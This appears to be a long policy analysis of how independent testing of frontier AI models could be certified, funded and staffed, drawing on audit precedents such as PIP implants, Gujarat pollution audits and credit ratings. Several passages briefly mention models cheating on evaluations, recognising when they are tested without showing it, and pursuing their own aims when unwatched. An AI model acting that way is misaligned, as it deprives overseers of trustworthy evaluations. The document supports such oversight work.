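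Certifying people makes sense when methods change every few months, because a good assessor can learn a new test, while a certificate for an old test becomes worthless. But Britain's plan is voluntary, and its £11 million is less than a fifth of what AISI probably spends in a year. The plan won't give a qualified British assessor access to Lumen. Britain is improving assessors' skill but isn't creating customers for them. Illinois has created customers, though without checking assessors' skill. Some employers ignored New York's law, which suggests that creating customers also takes enforcement.

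### How PIP kept its certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone that no authority had approved for medical use. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010 after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. The implants carried the CE mark required for sale in Europe. PIP got it with the approval of TÜV Rheinland, a German company acting as a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a national authority.

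TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's employees hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors checked the company's quality system but did not test the implants or read the business records. A patient who later sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

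In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence of a fault. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had done enough, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found it negligent.

TÜV Rheinland was large, experienced and officially approved, so a closer check of its credentials would probably have changed nothing. The problem was the job that European law assigned to certifiers. An Illinois auditor will do a similar job, comparing a developer's conduct with a published plan. Northlight could show that auditor perfect records for Lumen while its staff used a less restricted version missing from those records.

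Training a large model uses an enormous amount of computing, so an AI auditor could compare Northlight's computing bills with the training runs it had declared, much as an inspector could have looked for the missing gel invoices. The auditor could also test the version customers were using, on a day Northlight hadn't chosen. A licence could make both checks compulsory. European rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to the makers of higher-risk devices, but the minimum is one visit every five years, and an AI developer might release 30 models in that time.

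A device maker in Europe can apply to any suitable notified body, so other manufacturers may look for a lenient one instead of deceiving their certifier as PIP did. In 2012 the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* reported that journalists posing as the makers of a hip implant with serious design faults had found a notified body willing to approve it.

### Why electrical safety marks work better

American product testing is a more encouraging precedent for supporters of licensed private laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, requires certification for many kinds of electrical equipment used at work but does none of the testing. Since 1988 it has recognised private laboratories to do that work, and there are now about 20. The best known, UL, began in the 1890s with the support of fire insurers worried about electric wiring.

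The manufacturer picks and pays the laboratory, as in the AI schemes. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular standards, audits its work and charges it for the cost. The laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, whereas some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft for the government. The laboratory also has to inspect factories after certifying a product, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to submit a good sample and then sell a cheaper version.

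Testing of children's products is an even closer parallel to pre-deployment testing. After large recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress required manufacturers and importers to have children's products tested before sale. The laboratory must have ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and be accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A manufacturer may use its own laboratory only if the commission is satisfied that the company can't improperly influence the results.

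These systems differ from TÜV Rheinland's work at PIP in three ways. The laboratories test the product itself. People besides the government have a reason to look for the result, and electrical inspectors, shops and insurers may refuse equipment without a recognised mark. The tests also have clear criteria for failure. Paint on a toy fails if it contains more than 90 parts per million of lead, so two honest laboratories should get about the same answer. It is hard to say how many fires or poisonings the testing has prevented, because building codes and better manufacturing also helped.

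The system works less well with a new kind of product. When hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, there was no safety standard for their combined battery and electrical systems. UL published one early in 2016, and the commission then told manufacturers to meet it. Later that year it announced a recall of about half a million hoverboards. AI testers nearly always lack an established standard to test against, as those laboratories did with hoverboards in 2015.

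Some AI tests are more like the test for lead than others. One laboratory can check whether a known method of attack still gets past Lumen's safeguards, and another can repeat the check. It is much harder to determine whether Lumen would pursue its own aims when unwatched. Licences could cover the repeatable tests first and add others as the methods improved, as long as nobody mistook a pass for a finding that the whole model was safe.

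### Would the most lenient tester win?

Competition among testers can reward speed and skill, but Northlight might prefer the tester that finished soonest and found the least. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. The state licensed every testing station, yet stations with more local competitors passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere the next time.

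An IVO with three or four possible clients would be more tempted to be lenient than a garage with thousands. Credit-rating agencies, which were also approved by the government and paid by the companies they rated, gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

The main remedy in the U.S. House of Representatives bill is to revoke the licence of an IVO whose verified models turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a good reason to report faults, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by reporting every fault, however minor. If a report recommended 200 corrections, an official would struggle to find the few important ones. The under secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations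 and say which ones should delay a release.

Revocation also comes late, possibly after a disaster, and would be hard to use in a small market. If three IVOs served the whole industry, closing one would leave a third of the developers without a tester. The under secretary would need milder penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new clients.

A better remedy would catch lenient testers before anyone was hurt. The bill lets the under secretary order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a second tester did this for a random sample of models each year, every IVO would know that a rival might check its work. The government could then publish how often each IVO had missed a serious fault. It would address the cause of leniency more directly if an outside administrator assigned the testers, as in the pooled funds, but neither California's laws nor the federal bill does this.

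### What should a certificate be worth in court?

Legal protection is one way to attract developers to a voluntary scheme. Someone who sues a developer for negligence normally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care in cases of injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified the model. The person suing would then have had to prove otherwise.

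Supporters could argue that such a reward costs taxpayers almost nothing and gives every developer a reason to be tested. But an injured person rarely has access to a developer's internal records, so the presumption could be very hard to overcome. It would also give developers more reason to choose a lenient tester, whose certificate would protect them just as well as a strict tester's.

California's lawmakers dropped the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that meets an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. Northlight could tell a jury that it had paid for a thorough audit, and the jury could decide how much that mattered. This seems a fair reward for a voluntary audit, although it may be too small to persuade a reluctant developer to buy one.

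A state that wanted to offer more could attach conditions. The presumption could apply only to the version the IVO tested and the dangers it tested for. A developer could lose the presumption by hiding information from the tester or ignoring a serious recommendation. A certificate covering biological risks would not help Northlight if Lumen broke into a bank.

The FRONTIER Act gives legal protection to the tester instead of the developer. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that phrase from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and it requires clear and convincing evidence.

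The argument for some protection is strong. A firm that charges a few million dollars a year can't pay for a disaster that costs billions, and it may not find an insurer that will cover one. Without protection, the most careful testers might leave the market first. But the bill protects testers too much. Suppose an IVO deliberately overlooked Lumen's hacking ability, and Lumen then did $2 billion of damage to companies' computers without hurting anyone. The companies could still sue Northlight, but they would have no claim against the IVO.

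A claim against the tester can matter when the manufacturer fails. After PIP went into liquidation, many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. Capping damages and requiring testers to carry insurance up to the cap would let careful testers stay in business while still penalizing carelessness. The insurer would also have a reason to check the tester's work before the next model arrived.

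## Whether the source of money bends the findings

A tester can be biased because it wants another contract, because its staff own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, or because a minister controls its budget. The best evidence on how often such bias changes what testers report comes from factories in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly audit. An outside auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state's pollution board. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

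In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 of these factories, most of them textile plants. Roughly half kept the old arrangement. Each of the others got a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements. An independent agency then made unannounced visits to a random sample of these factories and repeated the readings at the same spots. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the re-checks.

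At factories that chose their own auditors, the audits showed a pollutant within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. The new arrangement, under which factories did not hire their auditors, cut false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully at factories that had not hired them, so the improvement can't have come from using better auditors.

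The factories with more honest auditors also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports that emissions fell by 28 per cent, mainly because the worst polluters, which the board was most likely to punish, cut theirs. Even under the new arrangement, auditors gave more false passes for the pollutants that carried the heaviest penalties.

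Gujarat already had several safeguards that appear in proposals for AI. The state certified each audit team and renewed the certificate every two years. It barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could strike off an auditor for false reports. But Duflo and colleagues describe its reviews of auditors as mostly a formality. Auditors and factories told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, though a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Certification and rotation achieved little while the factory could still choose a lenient firm each time.

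### What carries over to AI

Random assignment, central payment and re-checks began together, so the experiment can't show what each would achieve alone. An auditor may have become honest because the factory could no longer drop him, or because someone might repeat his readings. The flat fee may also have helped by paying for work that auditors had been skipping. Pay for accuracy started a year later, so its effect can be partly separated from the others. Duflo and colleagues conclude that it made reports more truthful, but their evidence for this is not experimental.

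An AI fund that copied only the central pool would therefore adopt only one part of the package. Gujarat kept random assignment, and in 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors across the state without giving factories or officials any choice. Factories pay a fixed charge. The rollout shows that the method is practical on a large scale, although it was not a second experiment.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Some AI findings may be harder to re-check. The re-checkers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, and a second tester could repeat an attack on Lumen's safeguards, but two honest testers might disagree about whether Lumen would deceive its users. Re-checks also catch false results more easily than they catch omitted tests. Random assignment needs several testers who can do the same job, and for some dangers there may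 be only one or two.

The fall in emissions is less likely to carry over to AI testing than the gain in honesty, because Gujarat's board could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, whereas Northlight could read an honest report on Lumen and release the model anyway.

Experts' judgement can be biased by who they think they are working for, even when nobody falsifies data. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, especially on the measure that required more subjective judgement. A tester deciding whether a developer's safety argument is convincing has at least as much room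 for judgement.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. Many of these were collateralised debt obligations, which are claims on the payments from a bundle of debts. Standard & Poor's gave its top grade, AAA, to many of them between 2005 and 2007. By mid-2009, 80 per cent of those had fallen below "investment grade", the minimum many cautious investors accept, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Duflo and colleagues cite.

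That number alone does not prove bias, because many people who earned no fees also misjudged the American housing market. Two studies they cite come closer to isolating the effect of money. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency and found that the surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more commercially minded ratings team. The agency evidently had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which honest mistakes would not easily explain.

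In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required upfront payment to the credit rating agencies. A theoretical model by Bolton and colleagues (2011) supports this rule, since it predicts more inflated ratings when some of the money arrives after the rating. AI testing contracts could easily copy the rule. Northlight would pay the full fee before testing began, so it couldn't withhold money after an alarming draft, although the tester might still want to be hired for the next model.

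### Arthur Andersen and Sarbanes-Oxley

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts and overstating its profits. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

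Many people blamed the consulting fees, but the research was divided. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that non-audit fees made auditors less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail.

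The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, required each audit's lead partners to change every five years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of audit firms, which three former SEC chairmen had supported.

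After the Act, the number of American companies correcting their published accounts rose to a peak in 2006 and then fell for several years. Better auditing may explain some of the fall, but the Act also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and required checks on internal controls, so the independence rules were not the only cause. Two decades later, PCAOB inspectors were still finding serious deficiencies at the largest audit firms.

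The ban on side services would matter for AI, where a firm might help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them, to use Desai's example. Under a rule as strict as the one for company auditors, Accenture would struggle to qualify as Anthropic's evaluator while the two companies also sell services together.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

Suppose a tester used to work at Northlight and still owns $3 million of its shares. If a bad report on Lumen cut the share price by a tenth, the tester would lose $300,000, more than anyone below AISI's senior leadership earns in a year. The shares could also tempt the tester to be harsh on Harrow, Northlight's rival.

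Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, and would make everyone else on the team disclose any they own. They don't propose a complete ban because many experts own such shares, and former employees of private companies can't always sell quickly. They leave open the question of index funds that hold shares in a developer.

A testing firm can also depend too heavily on one client. In other kinds of auditing, the warning level is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees coming from one client. A firm that earned all its fees in equal shares from five AI developers would get 20 per cent from each, which is above that level. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI, or that testing firms could find other kinds of work.

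Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out one commercial tester's rules. Apollo charges a fair market price but refuses any payment that depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from companies it tests, and it removes staff from work on any developer in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but they cover individual contracts and staff and don't remove Apollo's incentive to keep its clients.

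Job moves are common in AI, and the prospect of one may affect a tester's judgement. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. But Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because good work attracted the offers. A cooling-off period addresses bias towards future employers, but it could also weaken the incentive to do accurate work and shrink an already small supply of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a developer's recent employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit.

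AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing and research organisations, requires testers to disclose possible conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its treatment of family and friends is too lenient. It also requires testers to disclose a competitor's part-ownership but doesn't expressly bar that competitor from controlling them. An undisclosed job offer seems the most serious of these gaps, given what happened with credit analysts.

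*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), an earlier paper by the same critic, attacks the forum's members for their overlapping boards and career paths and for their funding from effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible and has financed much AI safety work. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, for example, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Pooled funds run by Longview also support METR.

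Some testers also have personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI developers. Gyges, who quotes this, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that the investigator was examining a spouse's organisation, but a good rule would also cover appointments still under discussion.

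Critics also worry that evaluators and developers think alike, which could bias findings in either direction. An evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may see danger in weak evidence, but may also trust a developer whose leaders share the fear. The evaluator and developer may both pay too little attention to ordinary harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects good applicants. Kalkar and colleagues want independent testing to cover such harms too, and warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry.

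In the evaluators' defense, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former developer employees are well suited to judging what models can do. METR also refuses money from AI companies and donations from the leading developers' employees. Its ties to developers did not prevent it from criticizing Anthropic's risk report in February, although one case can't show what evaluators without such ties would have written.

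METR's donation rule does not cover investors. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants, among its supporters. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, has provided much of the money for those grants. There is no public evidence that this changed anything METR wrote. Still, a rule that covers a junior employee of Anthropic but not one of its early investors is hard to justify, and METR could at least name such investors in each report.

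### Pressure from a minister

A public tester can shade its findings even if no company has ever paid it. Suppose AISI found that Lumen could help a beginner make a biological weapon, just as Northlight was deciding whether to build a data centre in Britain. The minister could ask for more checks until after the announcement, or move the biology team's budget to another subject, without ordering a false report. Staff who expected this might soften the report before anyone asked.

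In September 2019 President Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama. The local office of the National Weather Service quickly and correctly told the public that Alabama would see no impact. Five days later its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued an unsigned statement criticising the local office. An independent review later found that NOAA's acting head had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. No company had paid for the statement, and the policy had not prevented it. NOAA is part of the Commerce Department, as is CAISI's parent body.

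Political pressure can also push a tester towards alarming findings. An American administration competing with China has reason to welcome a report of flaws in a Chinese model, though outsiders could at least repeat CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain than financial ones. A payment usually leaves a record, but a minister's displeasure or the effect of moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House may not.

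Governments can also choose testers for their opinions. According to Curi, some White House officials think existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies, and one former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack instead. Replacing METR with people who shared the administration's outlook would not solve the problem of shared views. Having public testers in two countries examine the same model would be a better protection, since they would answer to different politicians. In September, the White House asked to see new models before AISI did, which shows how easily one government could weaken that arrangement.

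### Who has power over the tester?

The funder can influence a tester, but so can whoever picks it, anyone who can block publication of its findings, and whoever can dismiss it, including by refusing it access to the next model.

| Option | Who picks the tester? | Who pays? | Who can block publication? | Who can dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small public institute | The government, but the developer must grant access | Taxpayers | Ministers or officials | Ministers; a developer can also withhold its next model |
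| Developer-pays model | The developer | The developer | The developer, through the contract | The developer |
| User fee | A public body | The developer, at a set price | The public body or the politicians above it | The legislature or government |
| Levy and pooled fund | A separate administrator | All large developers | Depends on the fund's rules on redaction | The administrator |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, in which members may vote | Its members | The organisation | Its board |
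| Accredited private testers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer in part, through redaction | The developer, or the licensing office |

METR refuses developers' money, but this changes only the second answer in the developer-pays row. The developer still invites METR and can end its access. METR has gained some freedom to publish. In its early tests, confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. By November 2026 it could publish its broadest conclusions about Anthropic, though the company removed much of the evidence.

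On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the assessors good choices but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Because the company picked all four, the public can't know what a tester OpenAI disliked would have found, even if all of them are honest.

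Losing access can also silence researchers whom no developer hired. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour". Under this arrangement, a developer would promise not to sue or cut off researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed agreed rules. This would protect research on models already on the market but would not give researchers access to unreleased ones.

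User fees and pooled funds reduce any single developer's power more than the other options do, but they still leave room for indirect pressure. Drug companies can't replace the FDA with another reviewer, but they negotiate its review deadlines, and those deadlines may have affected drug safety. An AI fund could choose an excellent tester and still let a developer such as Northlight redact all the important findings.

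### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The Gujarat package has the strongest support, if a fund adopts all of it. Re-checks might be the easiest part to start with. Northlight and its testers could agree to have another team repeat a random tenth of the tests on Lumen. Pay for accuracy has weaker evidence and is harder to copy, because somebody has to know the right answer. It could work with practice models in which an accreditor has hidden a dangerous ability.

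Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved the results of financial audits. AI testers could adopt this practice cheaply, though a signature has less effect if nobody checks the work.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is a popular safeguard, but it can make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had looked at it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high gave inflated estimates, and they inflated them further when they had to disclose how they were paid. The guessers did not discount the advice enough. A regulator comparing several reports might make better use of a disclosure than the guessers did, but the conflict of interest would remain.

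Bans on owning shares, cooling-off periods and limits on income from one client are plausible remedies, but there is better evidence that these conflicts cause problems than that the rules prevent them. Much the same is true of fixed terms and protected budgets for public testers. In Gujarat, certification and rotation failed to keep auditors honest while factories chose their own auditors.

Another untested idea is to have insurers pay the testers. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural customers for accurate reports, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has little reason to pay for tests of dangers that its policy excludes. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence on alternatives to recommend any payment model, and wanted progress by the end of the year. Since then Anthropic has chosen Accenture and is paying it directly.

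A pooled fund could produce better evidence by running its own experiment. The developer would choose the tester for a random half of new models, and the administrator would choose for the other half. A separate team would then repeat some of the tests without knowing who had chosen the first tester. Five developers each releasing a model every two months would supply only 30 models a year, far fewer than Gujarat's 473 factories, so a clear answer could take several years.

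## Whether enough skilled people can be hired, and what it would cost

Repeating tests and assigning testers at random both require several teams that can do the same work. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers already hire. A funding scheme could raise plenty of money and still add little testing if new teams hired their staff from existing ones.

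### Five kinds of expertise

Machine-learning engineers build the tests and keep them running. METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years of cloud computing experience to maintain systems that run many thousands of isolated software environments at once. If some of those environments break during a test, a model can fail tasks it could otherwise do, and the tester may report a misleadingly low score.

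Cyber security specialists judge whether a model's hacking skills would matter outside the test. CAISI wanted someone who could relate those skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, to the tactics of real attackers. It also advertised for someone to design and run national security tests of advanced biological models, and cited a "severe shortage of candidates". Chemistry needs its own experts, since a virologist may not know which step in making a nerve agent is the hard one.

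Experimental design matters most when people take part in the test. To compare people with models, UK AISI has to decide whether participants may use the internet, how much time they get, whether to reward good performance and how to check that they are paying attention. A dangerous model can look harmless if the participants using it are bored and careless.

The fifth skill is secure operations. A testing team holds unreleased models and instructions for getting past their safeguards, so it needs people who can protect both. AISI regularly has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses, and in July 2026 it was recruiting a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. Embedded work also calls for investigators, and METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*.

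One person rarely has all five skills, and a good CV does not prove any of them. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to take proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories. Where possible, the organisers would hide practice cases among the real ones, so that evaluators would not know when someone was checking their work.

### What the jobs pay

Public institutes advertise much lower salaries than the employers they compete with. The AI Security Institute's advert *Misuse Red Team* offers £65,000 to £145,000 for people to attack models' safeguards. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered up to $197,200 for a testing job at CAISI. METR's range for staff who run its evaluations starts at $285,548, and its advert says exceptional researchers could earn much more than the stated maximum.

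Developers advertise similar work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* covers building and evaluating autonomous AI systems, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* includes building evaluations of dangerous abilities. The Alan Turing Institute, a publicly funded research institute, advertised its *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) role at less than AISI's lowest salary.

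| Employer | Advertised salary | In dollars, at $1.33 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,241 | $61,000–$68,000 |
| AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | $86,000–$193,000 |
| CAISI, through NIST | $121,785–$197,200 | Same |
| METR | $285,548–$503,116 | Same |
| OpenAI | $295,000–$445,000, plus equity | Same |
| Anthropic | $320,000–$850,000 | Same |

These ranges cover different levels of seniority, and living in London or Washington costs less than living near San Francisco. Even so, METR's lowest salary is about 45 per cent higher than CAISI's highest. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. That looks right compared with OpenAI's advert, excluding equity, but Anthropic's maximum is far higher. OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for the most senior testing job, head of preparedness, according to *OpenAI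 Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* (Shibu, 2025).

The pay gap may be growing. In late 2025, METR advertised research jobs at $250,000 to $450,000. It has since merged them into one post, and both ends of the pay range have risen by more than a tenth. The AI Security Institute has raised basic salaries but not total pay. An earlier advert offered a total of £85,000 to £95,000 at the institute's fourth level, including a base of £42,495. The base is now £47,355, but the technical allowance has shrunk, so the total is the same.

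### Special powers, borrowed staff and contractors

Paying that allowance is itself a special power, since AISI's posts fall outside the normal pay framework for the government's digital staff. At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half of the £145,000. AISI also pays pension contributions worth 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at that level. This approach has worked reasonably well. AISI has a staff of about 100, including former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though it pays far less than those companies do.

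Because candidates are scarce, CAISI can use "direct-hire authority", which speeds up selection but does not raise pay. Under this authority, CAISI does not have to score and rank applicants or give preference to veterans. It can extend an appointment to as long as four years without another competition. But a new employee may have to serve a one-year trial, and then loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. That risk might reasonably make an engineer with an offer from METR hesitate to join CAISI.

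Faster selection also does little to shorten security checks. In September 2026 the US cyber agency, CISA, was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before, and about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That is two and a half times AISI's whole staff. Nationality rules narrow the field further. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a CAISI research scientist, required American citizenship. AISI can consider applicants of any nationality for some posts, and METR, as a non-profit, can sponsor skilled foreigners without entering the American visa lottery.

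Governments have also run broader recruitment drives. The White House reported in July 2024 that its "AI talent surge" had made more than 200 hires across government, though the figure covers many kinds of AI work besides testing. The Trump administration has a scheme, Tech Force, to recruit technologists from companies. The Jerusalem Post's *US government to use AI virtual agents* reported in September 2026 that officials would try out AI interviewers on Tech Force applicants. This could save recruiters time, but successful applicants might then have to wait for clearance.

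Secondments avoid the need to match a salary, because the home employer can go on paying it. AISI accepts some staff this way. An AI tester could not safely borrow staff from Northlight's rivals the way INPO borrows them from nuclear operators, so universities, hospitals and intelligence agencies would be better sources. Lending people out also leaves the lender with fewer staff for its own work. The six METR employees working at Anthropic equal almost a quarter of the 25 technical staff that METR lists.

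Fellowships mainly bring in people who are still learning. NIST recruits researchers through universities under its Professional Research Experience Program, and *PREP Research Associate* (NIST, 2026) offered one such position in applied AI for cybersecurity. A fellow could check grades or improve a set of chemistry questions, but someone experienced has to supervise. Fellowships may therefore leave less time for testing in the first year, even if they increase the supply of testers later.

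Several institutions can share one specialist team. The British government set up the Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024 to bring its experts together with universities and companies. The Alan Turing Institute is one of the partners. But sharing doesn't remove the pay problem, because one partner offers at most £51,241 for an AI security engineer and another offers at least £65,000.

Contracting has delivered the clearest products, such as Scale AI's 600-question chemistry test for CAISI, although that test took about 20 months. AISI's red team also works with Gray Swan, an AI security company. Kalkar and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, would let testers form consortia or hire specialist subcontractors when no single organisation has enough expertise. Kalkar and colleagues add that one lead organisation should stay accountable for the result. That organisation would need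 to know enough to notice when a subcontractor was wrong.

### How much of the work can AI agents do?

AI agents can already write many of the tests. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), EvalAgent built evaluations for 20 other AI agents in 14 fields. The evaluations ran and gave substantive results on the first attempt 65 per cent of the time, and they were as good as or better than those from other methods in 84 per cent of comparisons.

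A test that runs can still measure the wrong thing. The study had no answer key for what a good evaluation looks like, so it compared evaluations on qualities such as how relevant their measures were and how well their code was written. A specialist would still have to judge whether a high score on a biology test meant Lumen could help someone grow a pathogen. Agents have improved since the study appeared in May, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest they can handle long programming jobs. They are less dependable at working out what happened in an incident, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

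METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* shows what people still do. They connect each new model to the testing software, check the results carefully, read transcripts closely enough to spot bugs, write up conclusions for different audiences, and deal with developers and regulators. Many of these tasks involve deciding what a result means. For example, METR could not have worked out how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by running the test again.

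METR also acknowledges in the advert that it does not yet run its evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that formal roles in regulation would require. Its test of how long a task models can complete is close to the limit of what it can measure, and METR expected to start using a replacement within 6 to 18 months. Better models therefore save testers some work but also create work, because tests have to be replaced as models improve.

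Some of the new work comes from models that can recognise when they are being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used AI to make simulated situations more convincing. An auditor model creates a situation and plays it out with the model under test, while other models give feedback on how realistic it seems. The model under test then compares the result with records of real use. If it can't tell them apart, the test is probably realistic enough.

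The computing for this checking is cheap. One comparison, with 2,500 judgements for each combination of conditions, cost $12,800. Grading the model's behaviour and scoring its awareness of being tested made up only 2 to 5 per cent of the cost of generating the audits. But someone has to obtain records of real use and protect the privacy of the people in them. A model might also recognise a test without showing it, so a human investigator may need to examine its internal workings or compare its behaviour after release with its behaviour in testing.

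Testers should be wary of using a developer's models to check that developer's new ones. If Northlight's last model graded its new one, Lumen, it might miss flaws that both models share. Having Harrow's model grade some of the cases too would help, and a person could read those on which the two graders disagreed.

### A budget for 30 releases a year

The cost of routine testing depends heavily on how many releases need more than an automated check. The budget below assumes one tester that serves five developers and pays salaries like METR's.

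| Input | Figure | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | Assumed |
| Releases by each developer | 6 a year | Sourced: Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap at about two months |
| Automated round, for every release | 6 people for 2 weeks | Weeks sourced from UK AISI; people assumed |
| Second round, for half of releases | 8 people for 2 weeks | Weeks sourced from UK AISI; people and share assumed |
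| Deepest round, for one release in five | 10 people for 6 weeks | Assumed; UK AISI gives only "several weeks" |
| Working time | 40 weeks a year, half of it on live tests | Assumed |
| Average salary | $400,000 | Sourced: close to the middle of METR's range |
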